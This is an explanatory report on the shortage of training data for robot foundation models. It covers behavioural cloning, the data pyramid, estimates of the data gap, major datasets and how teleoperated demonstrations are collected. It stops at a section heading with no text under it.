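# The shortage of training data for robot foundation models and how it limits commercial use

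## What a robot foundation model learns from

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that engineers train on broad data to control robots across many tasks, and then adapt to particular ones. Most industrial robots instead use classical automation, in which an engineer designs a controller for a specific task from a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundation Models in Robotics* that this approach suits structured and predictable settings but adapts poorly, because each new task requires new programming. Learning from data replaces that programming with examples, which someone has to supply, and Psiris and colleagues list scarce data among the field's critical challenges.

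A robot foundation model learns from recorded examples. A person steers a robot through a task, or does the task by hand while wearing or holding sensors, and a computer stores the sensor readings alongside the movements. Roboticists call the time-ordered record of one attempt a trajectory. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produced for a model to imitate. The model uses these recordings to learn a policy, the function that turns sensor readings into the robot's next movements.

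### One training example

Folding a towel is a useful example because cloth has no fixed shape and the robot rarely meets the same starting position twice. *DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the appliance maker Midea and Tongji University that folds towels with two robot arms. In the trials, someone drops a towel at random into a basket beside a table, and the robot has five minutes to lift it out, spread it and fold it.

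In behavioural cloning, a model learns to mimic an expert's demonstrations (Potter, 2026, in *How to Train Your Robot*). A training example might come from the instant when a towel lies half spread and the operator is about to pull out a corner. The input for that instant is three camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "fold the towel". The target is what the operator made the arms do next, recorded as a short run of movement commands called an action chunk. In *FOMI* (2026), which presents a device for teaching robots tasks that involve a lot of contact, a chunk has 50 steps at 20 steps per second, or two and a half seconds of motion. The network produces a chunk from the input, and the training program measures how far it is from the recorded one. The program then slightly adjusts the network's parameters (DeMaVLA has 6.6 billion) to reduce the error,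 and moves to another instant.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), on a model from the electronics company Xiaomi, uses the standard objective. For a dataset of $N$ examples it amounts to this:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_{\theta}(\mathbf{a}_i \mid \mathbf{o}_i, l_i)$$

Each example $i$ is one instant from a demonstration, and the sum divided by $N$ is an average over all examples. $\mathbf{o}_i$ is the observation at that instant, $l_i$ is the instruction, and $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the recorded chunk of actions that starts there. $\pi_{\theta}$ is the policy, $\theta$ is its parameters, and $\theta^{*}$ is the parameter setting that maximizes the average. The expression after the logarithm is the probability (or, for continuous movements, the probability density) that the policy gives to the recorded actions, given the observation and instruction. Training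 therefore searches for the parameters that make the demonstrators' movements as probable as possible. The logarithm turns a product over many examples into a sum, and it heavily penalizes the policy for giving a near-zero probability to something an operator actually did.

Training uses probabilities rather than just the distance to the recorded movement because two operators may start the same fold from opposite corners. A network that minimised its average distance to both recordings would predict a movement to the middle of the cloth. Many current models avoid this with flow matching. During training, the program blends a recorded chunk $\mathbf{a}$ with random noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, as $\tau\mathbf{a} + (1-\tau)\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ with $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and the network learns the direction from the blend to the recorded movement. In use, Xiaomi's model starts from pure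 noise and takes five steps along the directions it predicts. Different noise can lead to different corners, either of which is a sensible place to start the fold.

The training objective measures how closely the policy imitates the demonstrations in the situations they contain, not whether it completes a task such as folding a towel. Most of the requirements on data follow from this.

### Two families of model

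A vision-language-action model begins as a vision-language model, a network trained on web images and text to relate pictures to words. Engineers then add a part that outputs movements. Physical Intelligence built the model in *π0* (2024) this way, training it on data from seven robot configurations and 68 tasks before training it further on laundry. The web data help the robot pick out a towel and relate it to the word "fold", but they don't show how hard to pull. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls most policies of this type reactive, because they go from the present observation to the next action without predicting how the action will change the scene. Training the action part requires action labels, which are recorded movements to compare its output with, although researchers can infer rough substitutes from the changes between video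 frames.

A world-action model predicts both the robot's movements and the scene that will follow, such as a pull on a cloth and how the cloth will hang afterwards. That makes ordinary video far more useful, because the later frames of a clip supply the correct answer for the scene prediction. In some of the designs that *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) covers, a single network removes noise from video and actions together, with a separate noise level for each, so a clip with no action record can still train the shared network. Other designs generate the future images first and then infer the movements that would produce them. Lu and colleagues judge neither approach better overall. They do cite one project, Dyna-2, which used up to a million hours of first-person video and in which world-action models learned better than vision-language-action models from footage without hand-movement labels.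 Generating images slows the robot down, however, so some models predict video only during training. A predicted scene can also look right but be one the arm cannot bring about.

### Pretraining and post-training

Both families usually learn in two stages. Pretraining uses the largest and most varied data. Post-training then uses a smaller, better matched dataset to fit the model to a robot, to instructions or to one job.

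*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* shows how different pretraining and post-training data can be. For pretraining, Xiaomi used more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people working with a handheld, sensor-equipped gripper, with no robot present. Each clip came with text describing how the scene changed. Post-training used about 10,000 hours of data, of which more than 7,200 came from the company's own robots. It had to adapt the model from handheld grippers to robot arms, and from descriptions of scene changes to commands.

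DeMaVLA was pretrained on about 5,000 hours of two-armed robot demonstrations and post-trained on 37 hours of folding, only three of them on towels. Towels came last in the collection order, after shirts, skirts and trousers, and Su and colleagues attributed the small figure to skills that carried over from the earlier garments. The model folded the towel in all 20 trials. A version of π0 that they tuned for the same folding tasks succeeded in 11 of 20, but the two models differed in design, pretraining data and the use of human corrections, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of any one of these. The case does show that three hours of towel recordings were enough only because thousands of other hours came first. A supplier needs to know whether a buyer is short of pretraining or post-training data, because the two are not interchangeable.

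### What makes a recording useful

Training data for a robot must first include a record of the actions taken, or allow them to be recovered. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the knowledge in human video as observational. A video of a person folding towels shows what happens to the cloth, but it may not reveal which action caused a change or whether a particular robot could perform it. A model trained only on such video could picture a folded towel but would have no way to command a motor. Software can reconstruct hand movements from video, but the model then learns to imitate the software's mistakes too. Ye and colleagues warn that a reconstructed motion can look geometrically plausible and still exceed the limits of the robot's joints or fail to hold the object.

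Recorded actions are of little use for training if they are not aligned in time with the sensor data. Cameras, joint sensors and touch sensors run at different rates and report with different delays. In *FELT* (2026), which deals with robots that use both sight and touch, the camera images arrived 0.315 seconds late, or about six steps at 20 steps per second. If this delay is not corrected, the image stored with the command "close" shows the gripper still moving towards the object. A robot trained on that data will tend to close its gripper too early, unless its own camera happens to have the same lag. The opposite error is just as bad. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that poor alignment can teach a robot to respond to a state that came after the movement. *FELT* measured the delay and subtracted it, and dropped any episode in which touch and image readings were more than a tenth of a second apart.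 *Chronos Policy* (2026) changes the model instead. Its policy receives the time of each observation and the time at which each action should run, and it copes better with mismatched timing in simulation and on real robots. Such a policy can only learn from recordings that keep their original timestamps, which is a reason to keep them after aligning the streams.

Contact is harder to capture. Images give only indirect evidence of force, slip, friction or how secure a grasp is, Ye and colleagues note, and most large robot datasets still lack touch as a standard signal. A policy trained without touch data may squeeze too hard or let an object slide. Tests may miss these faults, because a trial can count as a success even if the gripper crushes the object. Such faults matter little when a robot handles a towel, but a great deal when it has to press a connector into a socket.

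The variety of objects, places and starting positions in the data also matters. The training objective averages over the situations in the dataset, so a policy trained only on flat white towels on one table has had no pressure to learn to handle a striped one in a heap. Ye and colleagues argue that diversity often matters more than the number of trajectories, and that existing robot datasets lean heavily towards short tasks with little contact, such as picking up an object and putting it down. This weakness shows in simulation. On a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, Su and colleagues report that π0 succeeded in 65.9% of attempts with fixed starting positions and 58.4% when object positions and scene layouts varied. DeMaVLA succeeded in 88.4% and 86.8%, though the two models differ in more than their data. However, a selection rule that looks only for unusual trajectories will also pick up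 harmful ones.

Failures and recoveries are useful in training because a policy makes small errors that build on one another. If it grips a towel a centimetre off, the cloth hangs differently from anything in the demonstrations, the next prediction is a little worse, and soon the robot is in a state its training didn't prepare it for. Su and colleagues let the policy run while a person watched. When it went wrong, the person made an intervention, which meant taking over, bringing the robot back to a workable state and handing back control. They added only the person's correcting movements to the training set, because the training objective raises the probability of whatever actions it receives, including mistakes. Ye and colleagues describe household data from another project, PrimeBot, in which further expert demonstrations of clothes folding helped less and less, while corrections at points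 of failure kept helping.

A failed attempt is useful for training when it is labeled as a failure. Ye and colleagues would like collectors to record when each failure began, what caused it and how the recovery went. Many collectors now discard these trajectories or give them a one-word label. A later model from Physical Intelligence, π0.7, offers some evidence that even poor trajectories can help if the accompanying text is clear enough, though Ye and colleagues consider this evidence preliminary.

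The last property is a close match to the robot that will use the data. A robot's embodiment is the particular body a policy controls, with its arms, hands, joints and cameras. A movement that suits one embodiment may be wrong or impossible for another. In *DexRoam* (2026), a mobile two-armed robot learned from recordings of people. When the training data expressed the human movements as absolute positions converted to the robot's body, the robot failed every attempt at both tasks, under all three training strategies. Expressing the movements as changes relative to the robot itself made the same kind of data usable. Timing also mattered, as average success fell from 68.3% to 44.2% when the researchers left out the step that aligns human and robot motion by stage of the task.

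Mismatches between robots can be less visible. Two laboratories may record the same motion but store different numbers for it, because one measures from the robot's base and the other from the camera. A model trained on both datasets then receives contradictory numbers for the same motion. *Physical AI* observes that even on a single machine, a new camera, gripper or controller changes the learning problem. Ye and colleagues therefore want coordinate conventions, calibration and controller settings stored with every dataset, and a buyer who finds them missing should expect problems later.

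### The data pyramid

Few sources of training data offer both variety and a close match to the robot that will do the job. Recordings from that robot match best, but making them requires the robot, a person and a place to work. Web footage covers nearly every kind of room and object but doesn't match any robot. Researchers draw this trade-off as a pyramid. NVIDIA, describing its 2025 model GR00T N1, put web data and human video at the base, synthetic data in the middle and real-robot data at the top. Data nearer the top is scarcer but matches the robot more closely. Ye and colleagues divide the pyramid into five layers, listed here from the top down.

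| Source | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Real-robot data | Images, robot states, commands the robot can execute, and their outcomes | Cheap growth: every hour needs hardware, an operator and a reset of the scene |
| Handheld gripper data | Images, with the path and opening of the gripper | The robot's joint positions |
| Video of people at work | Real physics, skilled hands, everyday variety | Actions, except by reconstruction |
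| Simulation | Executable actions, exact positions and contacts | Exact physics |
| General web data | Images, video and language on almost any subject | Robot actions, contact forces and their consequences |

NVIDIA's version of the pyramid places simulation above human video, and Ye and colleagues place it below. Both placements are defensible. Simulation produces commands that a real robot can run, which video of a person does not, but the video shows how real friction and cloth behave. Ye and colleagues say that their order is an overall judgement and that not every property changes steadily from one layer to the next. The pyramid is therefore safer to read as a list of what each source lacks than as a ranking of quality.

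Developers combine the layers, and the bottom layer makes up most of recent mixtures. NVIDIA pretrained GR00T 2, a world-action model from November 2026, on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of handheld gripper data and 23,500 hours of teleoperation, in which a person controls a real robot remotely while its sensor readings and motions are recorded. These figures come from *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* by the Huxiu journalist 易 (2026). Teleoperation accounts for a little over 5% of the hours. Nobody yet knows whether that is a good proportion. Ye and colleagues find no established best mixture and few experiments that isolate the contribution of one source, and they find that some strong models were pretrained mainly or only on robot data.

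Language models did not have this problem at the start. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text that people had already written and put online for other purposes. As Potter explains, text also contains the correct answers for training. A program hides the end of a passage, has the model continue it, and compares the result with the original. Cutting the same passage at different points produces many examples. People fold towels every day too, but this leaves no record of how their fingers moved. Only the data at the base of the pyramid existed before anyone wanted to train a robot. To produce the rest, people have to build simulators, wear cameras, use handheld grippers or operate robots.

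## How large the shortage is

The best-known estimate of the shortage is 100,000 years. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, published it in August 2025. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about that long to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings. Both numbers depend on what is counted, and the datasets of 2026 have already changed the one-year figure.

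### Turning tokens into years

Developers measure text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes, and they measure robot data in hours. Goldberg credits the conversion between the two to Kevin Black, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, who posted it on the social network X on 12 November 2024. It replaces each token with the time a person would take to read it:

$$\text{years} = \frac{T}{k \times r \times 60 \times 8{,}760}$$

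Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the training text, $k$ is the number of tokens per word and $r$ is reading speed in words per minute. The other two numbers are the minutes in an hour and the hours in a year, so the calculation assumes reading 24 hours a day.

Goldberg gave most of the inputs in interviews. In Automated's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), Goldberg uses the 10,000 hours of robot data that Physical Intelligence had collected and rounds this to one year. For text, Goldberg uses the training data of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, which would take about 1.2 billion hours to read. That is 120,000 years if a year is again rounded to 10,000 hours, or 137,000 years at the actual 8,760 hours. The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025) gives the reading speed as 238 words per minute. At that speed, 1.2 billion hours is about 17 trillion words, or 22 trillion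 tokens at 1.3 tokens per word. It is less clear how images are counted. The August editorial includes them, but in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) Goldberg describes the 100,000 years as reading time for text alone.

The result depends far more on the size of the text collection than on the reading speed. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumed 300 words per minute and arrived at 100 million hours of reading. (The post converts this to 20,000 years, but it is about 11,400.) At that speed, 100 million hours covers only 2.3 trillion tokens, about a tenth of what Goldberg's figures imply, which explains most of the difference between the two estimates. Text collections have also grown. An essay of June 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast site puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of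 tokens. At Goldberg's reading speed, 10 trillion tokens would take 61,000 years to read and 100 trillion would take 615,000. The estimate is therefore accurate to within a factor of about ten, which is enough to show that the gap was enormous in 2025.

Comparing token counts instead of reading time gives a similar ratio. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that Open X-Embodiment, a pool of robot data from many laboratories, holds about 1/200,000 as many tokens as a large language model's training text. Goldberg estimates that the same pool holds about 3,000 hours of data, which is about 1/290,000 of the 100,000 years of reading time.

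### The same sum in 2026

In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced a model trained on more than half a million hours of recordings, or about 57 years. A hundred thousand years, or 876 million hours, is about 1,750 times as long. Eight months earlier, the ratio was 100,000.

Much of that improvement comes from counting a different kind of data. Goldberg counted teleoperation, whereas Generalist recorded people wearing low-cost devices and used no robot recordings in pretraining. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 used 23,500 hours of teleoperation, or 2.7 years, so by Goldberg's measure the ratio is still about 37,000. Other developers report similar amounts. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists 20,000 hours of robot data for the model LingBot-VLA and "tens of thousands of hours" for Physical Intelligence's π*0.6. The amount of robot recordings used to train a leading model has therefore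 grown a few times over since 2024, while the amount of recordings of people has grown far faster.

Goldberg also wrote that, at current collection rates, a general-purpose robot built on a ChatGPT-sized dataset would arrive in 100,000 years. This estimate assumes that 100,000 years of data are needed and that one year of data is collected per year, so it holds only if nobody adds robots or operators. Rates have not stayed fixed. In early 2026, NVIDIA trained GR00T N1.7 on 20,854 hours of first-person video, and by November GR00T 2 used 19 times as much. Some of that footage may have existed earlier, so collection may have grown less than use. If a dataset starts with one year of data and doubles annually, it reaches 100,000 years of data in about 17 years; if it grows tenfold annually, it takes five. On The Investor's Podcast, Goldberg admitted to "sort of exaggerating to make a point" and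 agreed that there are ways to go faster.

Teleoperation is harder to speed up. Goldberg told The Robot Report that eight hours of work yield only eight hours of data, and even that is too high. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators spent 64 person-hours, including preparation, resets and breaks, to record 24 hours of demonstrations, or three hours of data for every eight hours of work. At that rate, collecting 876 million hours of data would take about 1.2 million full-time workers a year, or 120,000 workers a decade. No robotics company has close to that many workers, but the obstacle is money and organisation rather than thousands of years of waiting.

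*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post in the robotics newsletter It Can Think, reached a far more hopeful figure. Its target is 2 trillion useful tokens, the size of the text used to train Meta's Llama 2. It assumes that a robot records ten frames a second and that each frame is worth one token, so one robot running nonstop would need about 6,300 years. Allowing for idle time and dull footage raises this to 70,000. The post then divides by 1,000 for a fleet of robots, by ten for simulated data and by ten again for human video, and gets 0.7 years, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars. The last two divisions are too generous, because adding ten years of simulation and ten years of video to each robot-year makes 21 years of data, not 100. The answer should be 3.3 years, and even that assumes an hour of video or simulation is worth as much as an hour on a robot.

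### The datasets

Most of the large collections belong to companies. The newsletter Understanding AI named ABC-130K as the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks in 2026. Kryden's *The data shortage is now a business* reports that the dataset, from a startup called XDOF and researchers at Berkeley, contains 130,919 episodes on two-armed workstations and covers 195 tasks.

Teams that haven't collected their own data can combine existing datasets. For its world-action model, *UniWAM* (2026) draws about 10,000 hours from ten datasets, roughly half of robots and half of people. *RoboAtom* (2026) pools more hours from 16 sources, though nearly half are simulated. Smaller datasets can still be valuable for their variety. DROID, as described in *RxBrain* (2026), has only about 350 hours but covers 564 scenes in 52 buildings. Commercial collections include more than 100,000 hours that the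 data supplier Scale AI gathered in 2025, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, and 200,000 hours that Ambi Robotics gathered from working machines, according to a seminar notice from the MIT laboratory LIDS.

| Dataset | Hours | Kind of data | Date | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 2,000–3,000 | Robots of many types | 2023 | Open | IBM; Automated |
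| DROID | 350 | One-armed robots, teleoperated | 2024 | Open | *RxBrain* |
| RoboCOIN | 1,088 | Two-armed robots, teleoperated | 2025 | Open | *UniWAM* |
| ABC-130K | 3,598 | Two-armed robots, teleoperated | 2026 | Open | Kryden |
| RoboAtom-Data | 16,882 | Real robots (9,375) and simulation (7,508) | October 2026 | Pool of 16 sources | *RoboAtom* |
| π0 | 10,000 | Robot data | 2024 | Company-held | *Vision-Language-Action Models* |
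| Scale AI | Over 100,000 | Real-world robotics data | 2025 | Company-held | IBM |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 | Handheld gripper data | 2026 | Company-held | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| Ambi Robotics | 200,000 | Logs of package-sorting robots | 2025 | Company-held | MIT LIDS |
| GR00T 2 | 436,500 | First-person video (403,000), teleoperation (23,500), handheld gripper (10,000) | November 2026 | 100,000 hours of video open | 易 |
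| Generalist | Over 500,000 | Wearable devices on people | April 2026 | Company-held | Generalist |

Adding up the rows would count some recordings twice, because developers use one another's data. There is also no agreed world total. In a blog post, Peike Li cites an estimate from the investment firm Bessemer that all usable robot-manipulation data totals about 300,000 hours. Generalist alone reports more than that, so the two firms must define robot data differently.

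### What an hour is worth

Video is plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of footage, and Li estimates that all internet video totals about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Almost none of it comes with a record of the actions performed, so comparisons that treat every hour of data as equal are suspect.

*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) compares models pretrained on first-person human video with models pretrained on robot recordings, using RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. With 100 hours of each, robot data had a slight advantage in unfamiliar scenes, but with 500 hours or more of each, video gave better results in every setting. In unfamiliar scenes, 1,000 hours of video gave a success rate of 48.2%, compared with 45.6% for 5,000 hours of robot data. However, the researchers also made the video more varied as they added hours, which may explain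 part of its advantage.

A few hours of robot data can provide information that no amount of human video can. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that EgoScale, the research behind GR00T N1.7, used 20,854 hours of human video, about 50 hours of recordings of people wearing gloves and cameras arranged to match the robot, and about four hours of data from the robot itself. Those four hours are about 0.02% of the total, and they are the only part that records the robot's own movements. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which presents a new collection of first-person video of skilled work, likewise suggests combining its video with a small robot dataset, either by training on both together or by training on the video first.

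Repetition also makes each hour of data less valuable. Ambi's machines had recorded the equivalent of 22 years of data when Goldberg wrote that the largest teleoperation dataset held one year. Goldberg did not count Ambi's data towards a general-purpose robot, because it all came from sorting packages. It was still enough to improve a commercial sorting machine and to help develop a second product, which stacks boxes. A buyer comparing datasets can roughly gauge repetition by dividing hours by tasks. ABC-130K has about 18 hours for each of its tasks, and RoboAtom-Data has about five for each of its 3,334. Neither ratio is better in general, since a model may need many different tasks for pretraining and many hours of one task for a specific job.

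Successive frames in a recording are nearly identical. *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, by the venture capital firm Wing, points out that a second of video in which a gripper creeps towards a cup holds far less information than 30 tokens of text. Counting tokens instead of hours does not solve this problem, because software splits each image into many tokens. *RoboHarness* (2026) cites a model with about 16,000 hours of robot data that used 1.4 trillion tokens in pretraining. Goldberg's figures imply 22 trillion tokens and 1.2 billion hours, which is 16 times as many tokens and 75,000 times as many hours. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence whom Wing quotes, says the company's robot data is 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Levine and Goldberg may both be right, since they are measuring different things.

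### Whether robots need as much data as language models

All of these ratios use a language model's training data as the target, and nobody knows whether that is the right target for a robot. Goldberg thinks robots will need more, and argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a sentence is a single line of words from a vocabulary of perhaps 20,000, while a hand with fingers has about 20 independent ways to move. Each additional way to move multiplies the number of possible motions, so by this argument a model needs vastly more examples to cover them. But the argument includes every possible motion, and most are useless. Language models also learned to write after seeing only a tiny fraction of possible sentences.

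The main evidence that far less data could be enough comes from people. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, up to a million times fewer than a leading model is trained on, and notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. This shows that the amount of data a learner needs depends on how it learns, but not that anyone knows how to build a robot policy that learns as efficiently. A person also comes to the robot's controls with years of practice using their own hands.

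General-purpose AI models offer a more practical test, because they can control robots without training on a robot dataset. *RoboHarness* lists zero hours of robot training data for models such as Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6-luna, which it tested on picking up 100 different objects. 易 reports that the larger GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, a robot benchmark, but took 18.56 seconds for each inference. That may be acceptable for deciding which object to pick up next, but a robot catching a slipping cloth has to respond in a fraction of a second. The score gives little indication of how many recordings the model would need to learn that.

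## Collecting data by remote control of robots

Teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through a task, produces the recordings at the top of the data pyramid.

### A recording session

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes its data collection procedure in full. Fifty collectors at 13 institutions used 18 identical rigs. Each had one robot arm on a wheeled desk, two cameras beside the arm, a third on its wrist, and the hand controllers of a virtual-reality (VR) headset.

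To start a session, the collector moved the desk to a new place, such as another corner of a kitchen. The collector then aimed the side cameras and held a checkerboard in view so that software could calculate each camera's position relative to the arm. Next, the collector typed in every task possible there. Before each attempt, a program picked one at random to stop collectors from favouring easy tasks and nearby objects.

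During an attempt, the gripper followed the hand controller and the computer recorded 15 times a second. Afterwards the collector marked the attempt as a success or a failure. About 76,000 attempts succeeded and 16,000 failed, and the researchers released the recordings of both. Occasionally the program prompted the collector to change the scene, such as by changing the lighting or adding an object. After about 20 minutes of recordings, or up to 100 attempts, the collector moved the desk again.

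Collecting those 20 minutes takes much longer than 20 minutes, because after each recorded fold of a towel, someone has to crumple it and drop it back in the basket. *DexHub and DART* (2024) compares remote control of real and simulated robots. Operators of the simulated robots spent most of their time recording, while operators of the real ones lost time to resets and hardware failures.

The operator usually judges whether an attempt succeeded. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), software ended each simulated attempt once the scene met set conditions, but on the physical humanoid the operator decided when the task was complete. Larger projects add reviewers. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), inspectors looked for twelve faults, including a second try at a grasp, a bump against a neighbouring object and a failure to return the arm to its starting pose. Such checks can help more than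 extra recordings. In *AgiBot World Colosseo* (Bu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a table-wiping policy trained on 528 checked recordings scored 0.59 out of 1 for task completion. With 482 unchecked recordings added, the score was 0.41.

A remote-control session produces one file per attempt. In RoboMIND 2.0, each file holds colour and depth images from several cameras, the state of the robot's joints and its grippers or hands, and the movements of the operator's device. DROID stores each command in several forms, as joint angles and as gripper positions, so developers can choose the one their model needs.

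### Choosing a rig

Most rigs use either leader arms or a headset with controllers. Leader arms are copies of the robot's arms, often smaller, and the robot follows as the operator moves them. With a headset and controllers, software tracks the operator's hands and calculates the joint angles that would put the robot's grippers in matching positions.

| Rig | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Leader arms | The operator feels how far each joint can go, and motors in the copy can pass back forces | Each robot design needs a matching copy, and the operator stays at a station |
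| Headset and controllers | Cheap and adaptable to many robots, and the operator can walk beside the robot | No sense of resistance, and only a few preset shapes for a robot hand |
| Motion-capture suit | Control of single fingers, torso and head | More equipment, and software must convert human proportions to the robot's |
| Teach pendant (a handheld panel of buttons) | Precise movement in small steps | Far too slow for collecting demonstrations |

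Trials have produced different results on which control method is best. *KUKAloha* (2026) compared several on a construction robot's arm. With a VR or augmented-reality interface, operators succeeded in 35% of attempts and hit something in 55%. With leader arms, they succeeded in 60% and took 78 seconds per task. The teach pendant reached 85% success without a collision but took 259 seconds. The best compromise was leader arms plus software that automatically aligned the tool, which gave 80% success at 44 seconds per task.

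The VR controllers did much better in *Pixel* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had designed the leader arms of their wheeled humanoid for fine work at a table and the VR rig for tasks that involve the whole body. But when twelve people tried both after five minutes of practice, each device was faster at the kind of task intended for the other. Tidying pillows, which meant driving around furniture, took 35.3 seconds with leader arms and 39.0 with VR controllers and joysticks. Pouring beads from one wine glass into another took 36.9 seconds with leader arms and 29.1 with VR. The ranking evidently depends on the robot, the software and the task, so a collector should test the candidates with its own operators before placing a large order.

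*U-ARM* (2025) found that a low-cost leader arm cut task time by 39% compared with a handheld game controller, but also transmitted the operator's small slips directly to the robot.

Some robots need a mixture of remote control and direct guidance by hand. Hou and colleagues used two people to collect data with Tian Yi, a humanoid upper body on wheels. One moved the arms with a leader device while the other pushed the base around by hand, and the computer recorded the speed of the wheels.

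### Why the recordings fit the robot

A teleoperation file records the commands the robot received and what it did in response. The data therefore reflect the robot's own lag, joint limits and motor strength. The images come from the same cameras, in the same positions, that the policy will use. Developers do not have to guess how the movement of a human wrist would translate into a robot's. *Cortex 2.0* (2026), a paper on a model for warehouse robots, combines teleoperation with data from head-mounted cameras, body suits and handheld grippers, and credits teleoperation with "preserving exact embodiment dynamics".

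This match allows a simple test of a recording's quality. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1* describes a recording in which an arm picks a screw off the top of a water bottle. The researchers put the screw and bottle back where they were, send the arm the same commands, and see whether it picks up the screw again. Nobody can run that test on a video of a person without first converting the person's movements into robot commands.

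The match also depends on which numbers the collector keeps. When a robot presses on a surface, its arm stops but the operator's command can go further. In the controller that Tao and colleagues use, the torque at a joint includes the term

$$k_p\,(q^{\star} - q)$$

where $q^{\star}$ is the commanded position, $q$ is the actual position and $k_p$ is the stiffness setting. The gap between command and position therefore sets how hard the arm pushes. A file that holds only the positions the arm reached has lost this information, and a policy trained on it may touch a surface without pressing. A buyer should ask for both sets of numbers, plus the stiffness settings.

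### Missing touch

Most operators can't feel the object the robot is holding, so they have to judge the grip from images. *FACTR* (2025) compared leader arms with and without force feedback, in which motors push back on the operator's hands when the robot meets resistance. Without force feedback, operators often let the robot lose contact while tipping an object or lifting a box with two arms, because they could move the leader arms to positions that didn't match the robot's arms.

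Even with force feedback, operators lack the detailed sensations of a fingertip. In *The Missing Touch*, Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026) built a display of 32 tiny inflatable domes that reproduced the robot finger's pattern of contact on the operator's finger. Twelve people used it to press one of two buttons a centimetre apart without looking. With the display off, they overshot and doubled back, and some pressed at random until the right button went down. The full display reduced overshooting and doubling back. The researchers then trained the same model on demonstrations made with and without the display. The policy trained on demonstrations made with it succeeded more often and finished 29% faster. Their device moved in only two directions, so the size of the gain on a full robot arm is unknown.

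Feedback also makes demonstrations more consistent in how hard the operator pushes, which makes them easier for a policy to learn from. For *PACE* (2026), an operator plugged in two-pin connectors 162 times with force feedback and 162 times without, on the same rig. The correlation between the force curves of different attempts was 0.67 with feedback and 0.54 without.

Force and touch feedback also increases output. *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026) reports 100 attempts at assembling gears with the feedback and 100 without it. The operator succeeded 85 times in 75 minutes without the feedback and 93 times in 65 minutes with it, which raises the yield from 68 successful demonstrations an hour to 86. This rig displayed the forces visually, so collectors may be able to get some of the benefit without expensive motors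 in the controls.

A robot needs its own touch sensors to record touch data, even when the remote-control system gives the operator a sense of touch. Only 12,000 of the 310,000 trajectories in RoboMIND 2.0 include readings from such sensors.

### Slow motion

People work much more slowly when they control a robot remotely than when they use their own hands. *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026) timed two operators who steered a Unitree G1 humanoid with a headset and a foot controller. Carrying a tool took about 72 seconds, compared with 4 by hand, and painting took 149 seconds, compared with 47.

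Remote control is slow partly because operators can't see well. The robot's arm often hides the object, and with a fixed camera the operator can't lean over to look. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) names the obstructed view and the lack of touch as the main obstacles to faster motion. In the trials for *DexHub and DART*, operators who could not move their viewpoint collected data 21.7% more slowly. Delay also slows operators. If they see the result of a movement late, they have to move a little, wait and correct, or risk overshooting. Video sent to a headset adds delay and can make the wearer dizzy, so the operators in Tao and colleagues' study wore the headset round their necks, where it tracked their bodies, and watched the robot directly, which is possible only in the same room.

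A policy learns the pace and hesitation in a recording along with the movement, because each training target is a sequence of commands at fixed intervals. A policy that Bu and colleagues trained on an early batch of recordings paused for a long time before it moved. Reviewers had already noticed idle time in the data, and the team changed its collection rules and cut the idle frames.

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, corrected the slow pace of remotely controlled demonstrations after collection. They trained a model on DROID and on faster recordings from handheld grippers to predict how quickly a person with a gripper would travel each stretch of a DROID path. They then kept the path and replaced the timestamps. On 120 simulated tasks, a policy trained on the retimed data succeeded more often than one simply sped up by the same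 factor. Training only on the fastest DROID episodes, which were 1.5 times as fast as the whole set, made the policy only 1.07 times as fast. Retiming can therefore partly repair slow data, as long as nothing in the task depends on the original speed. It can't restore movements that the operator never attempted because they were too hard to do remotely.

### Few tasks in few rooms

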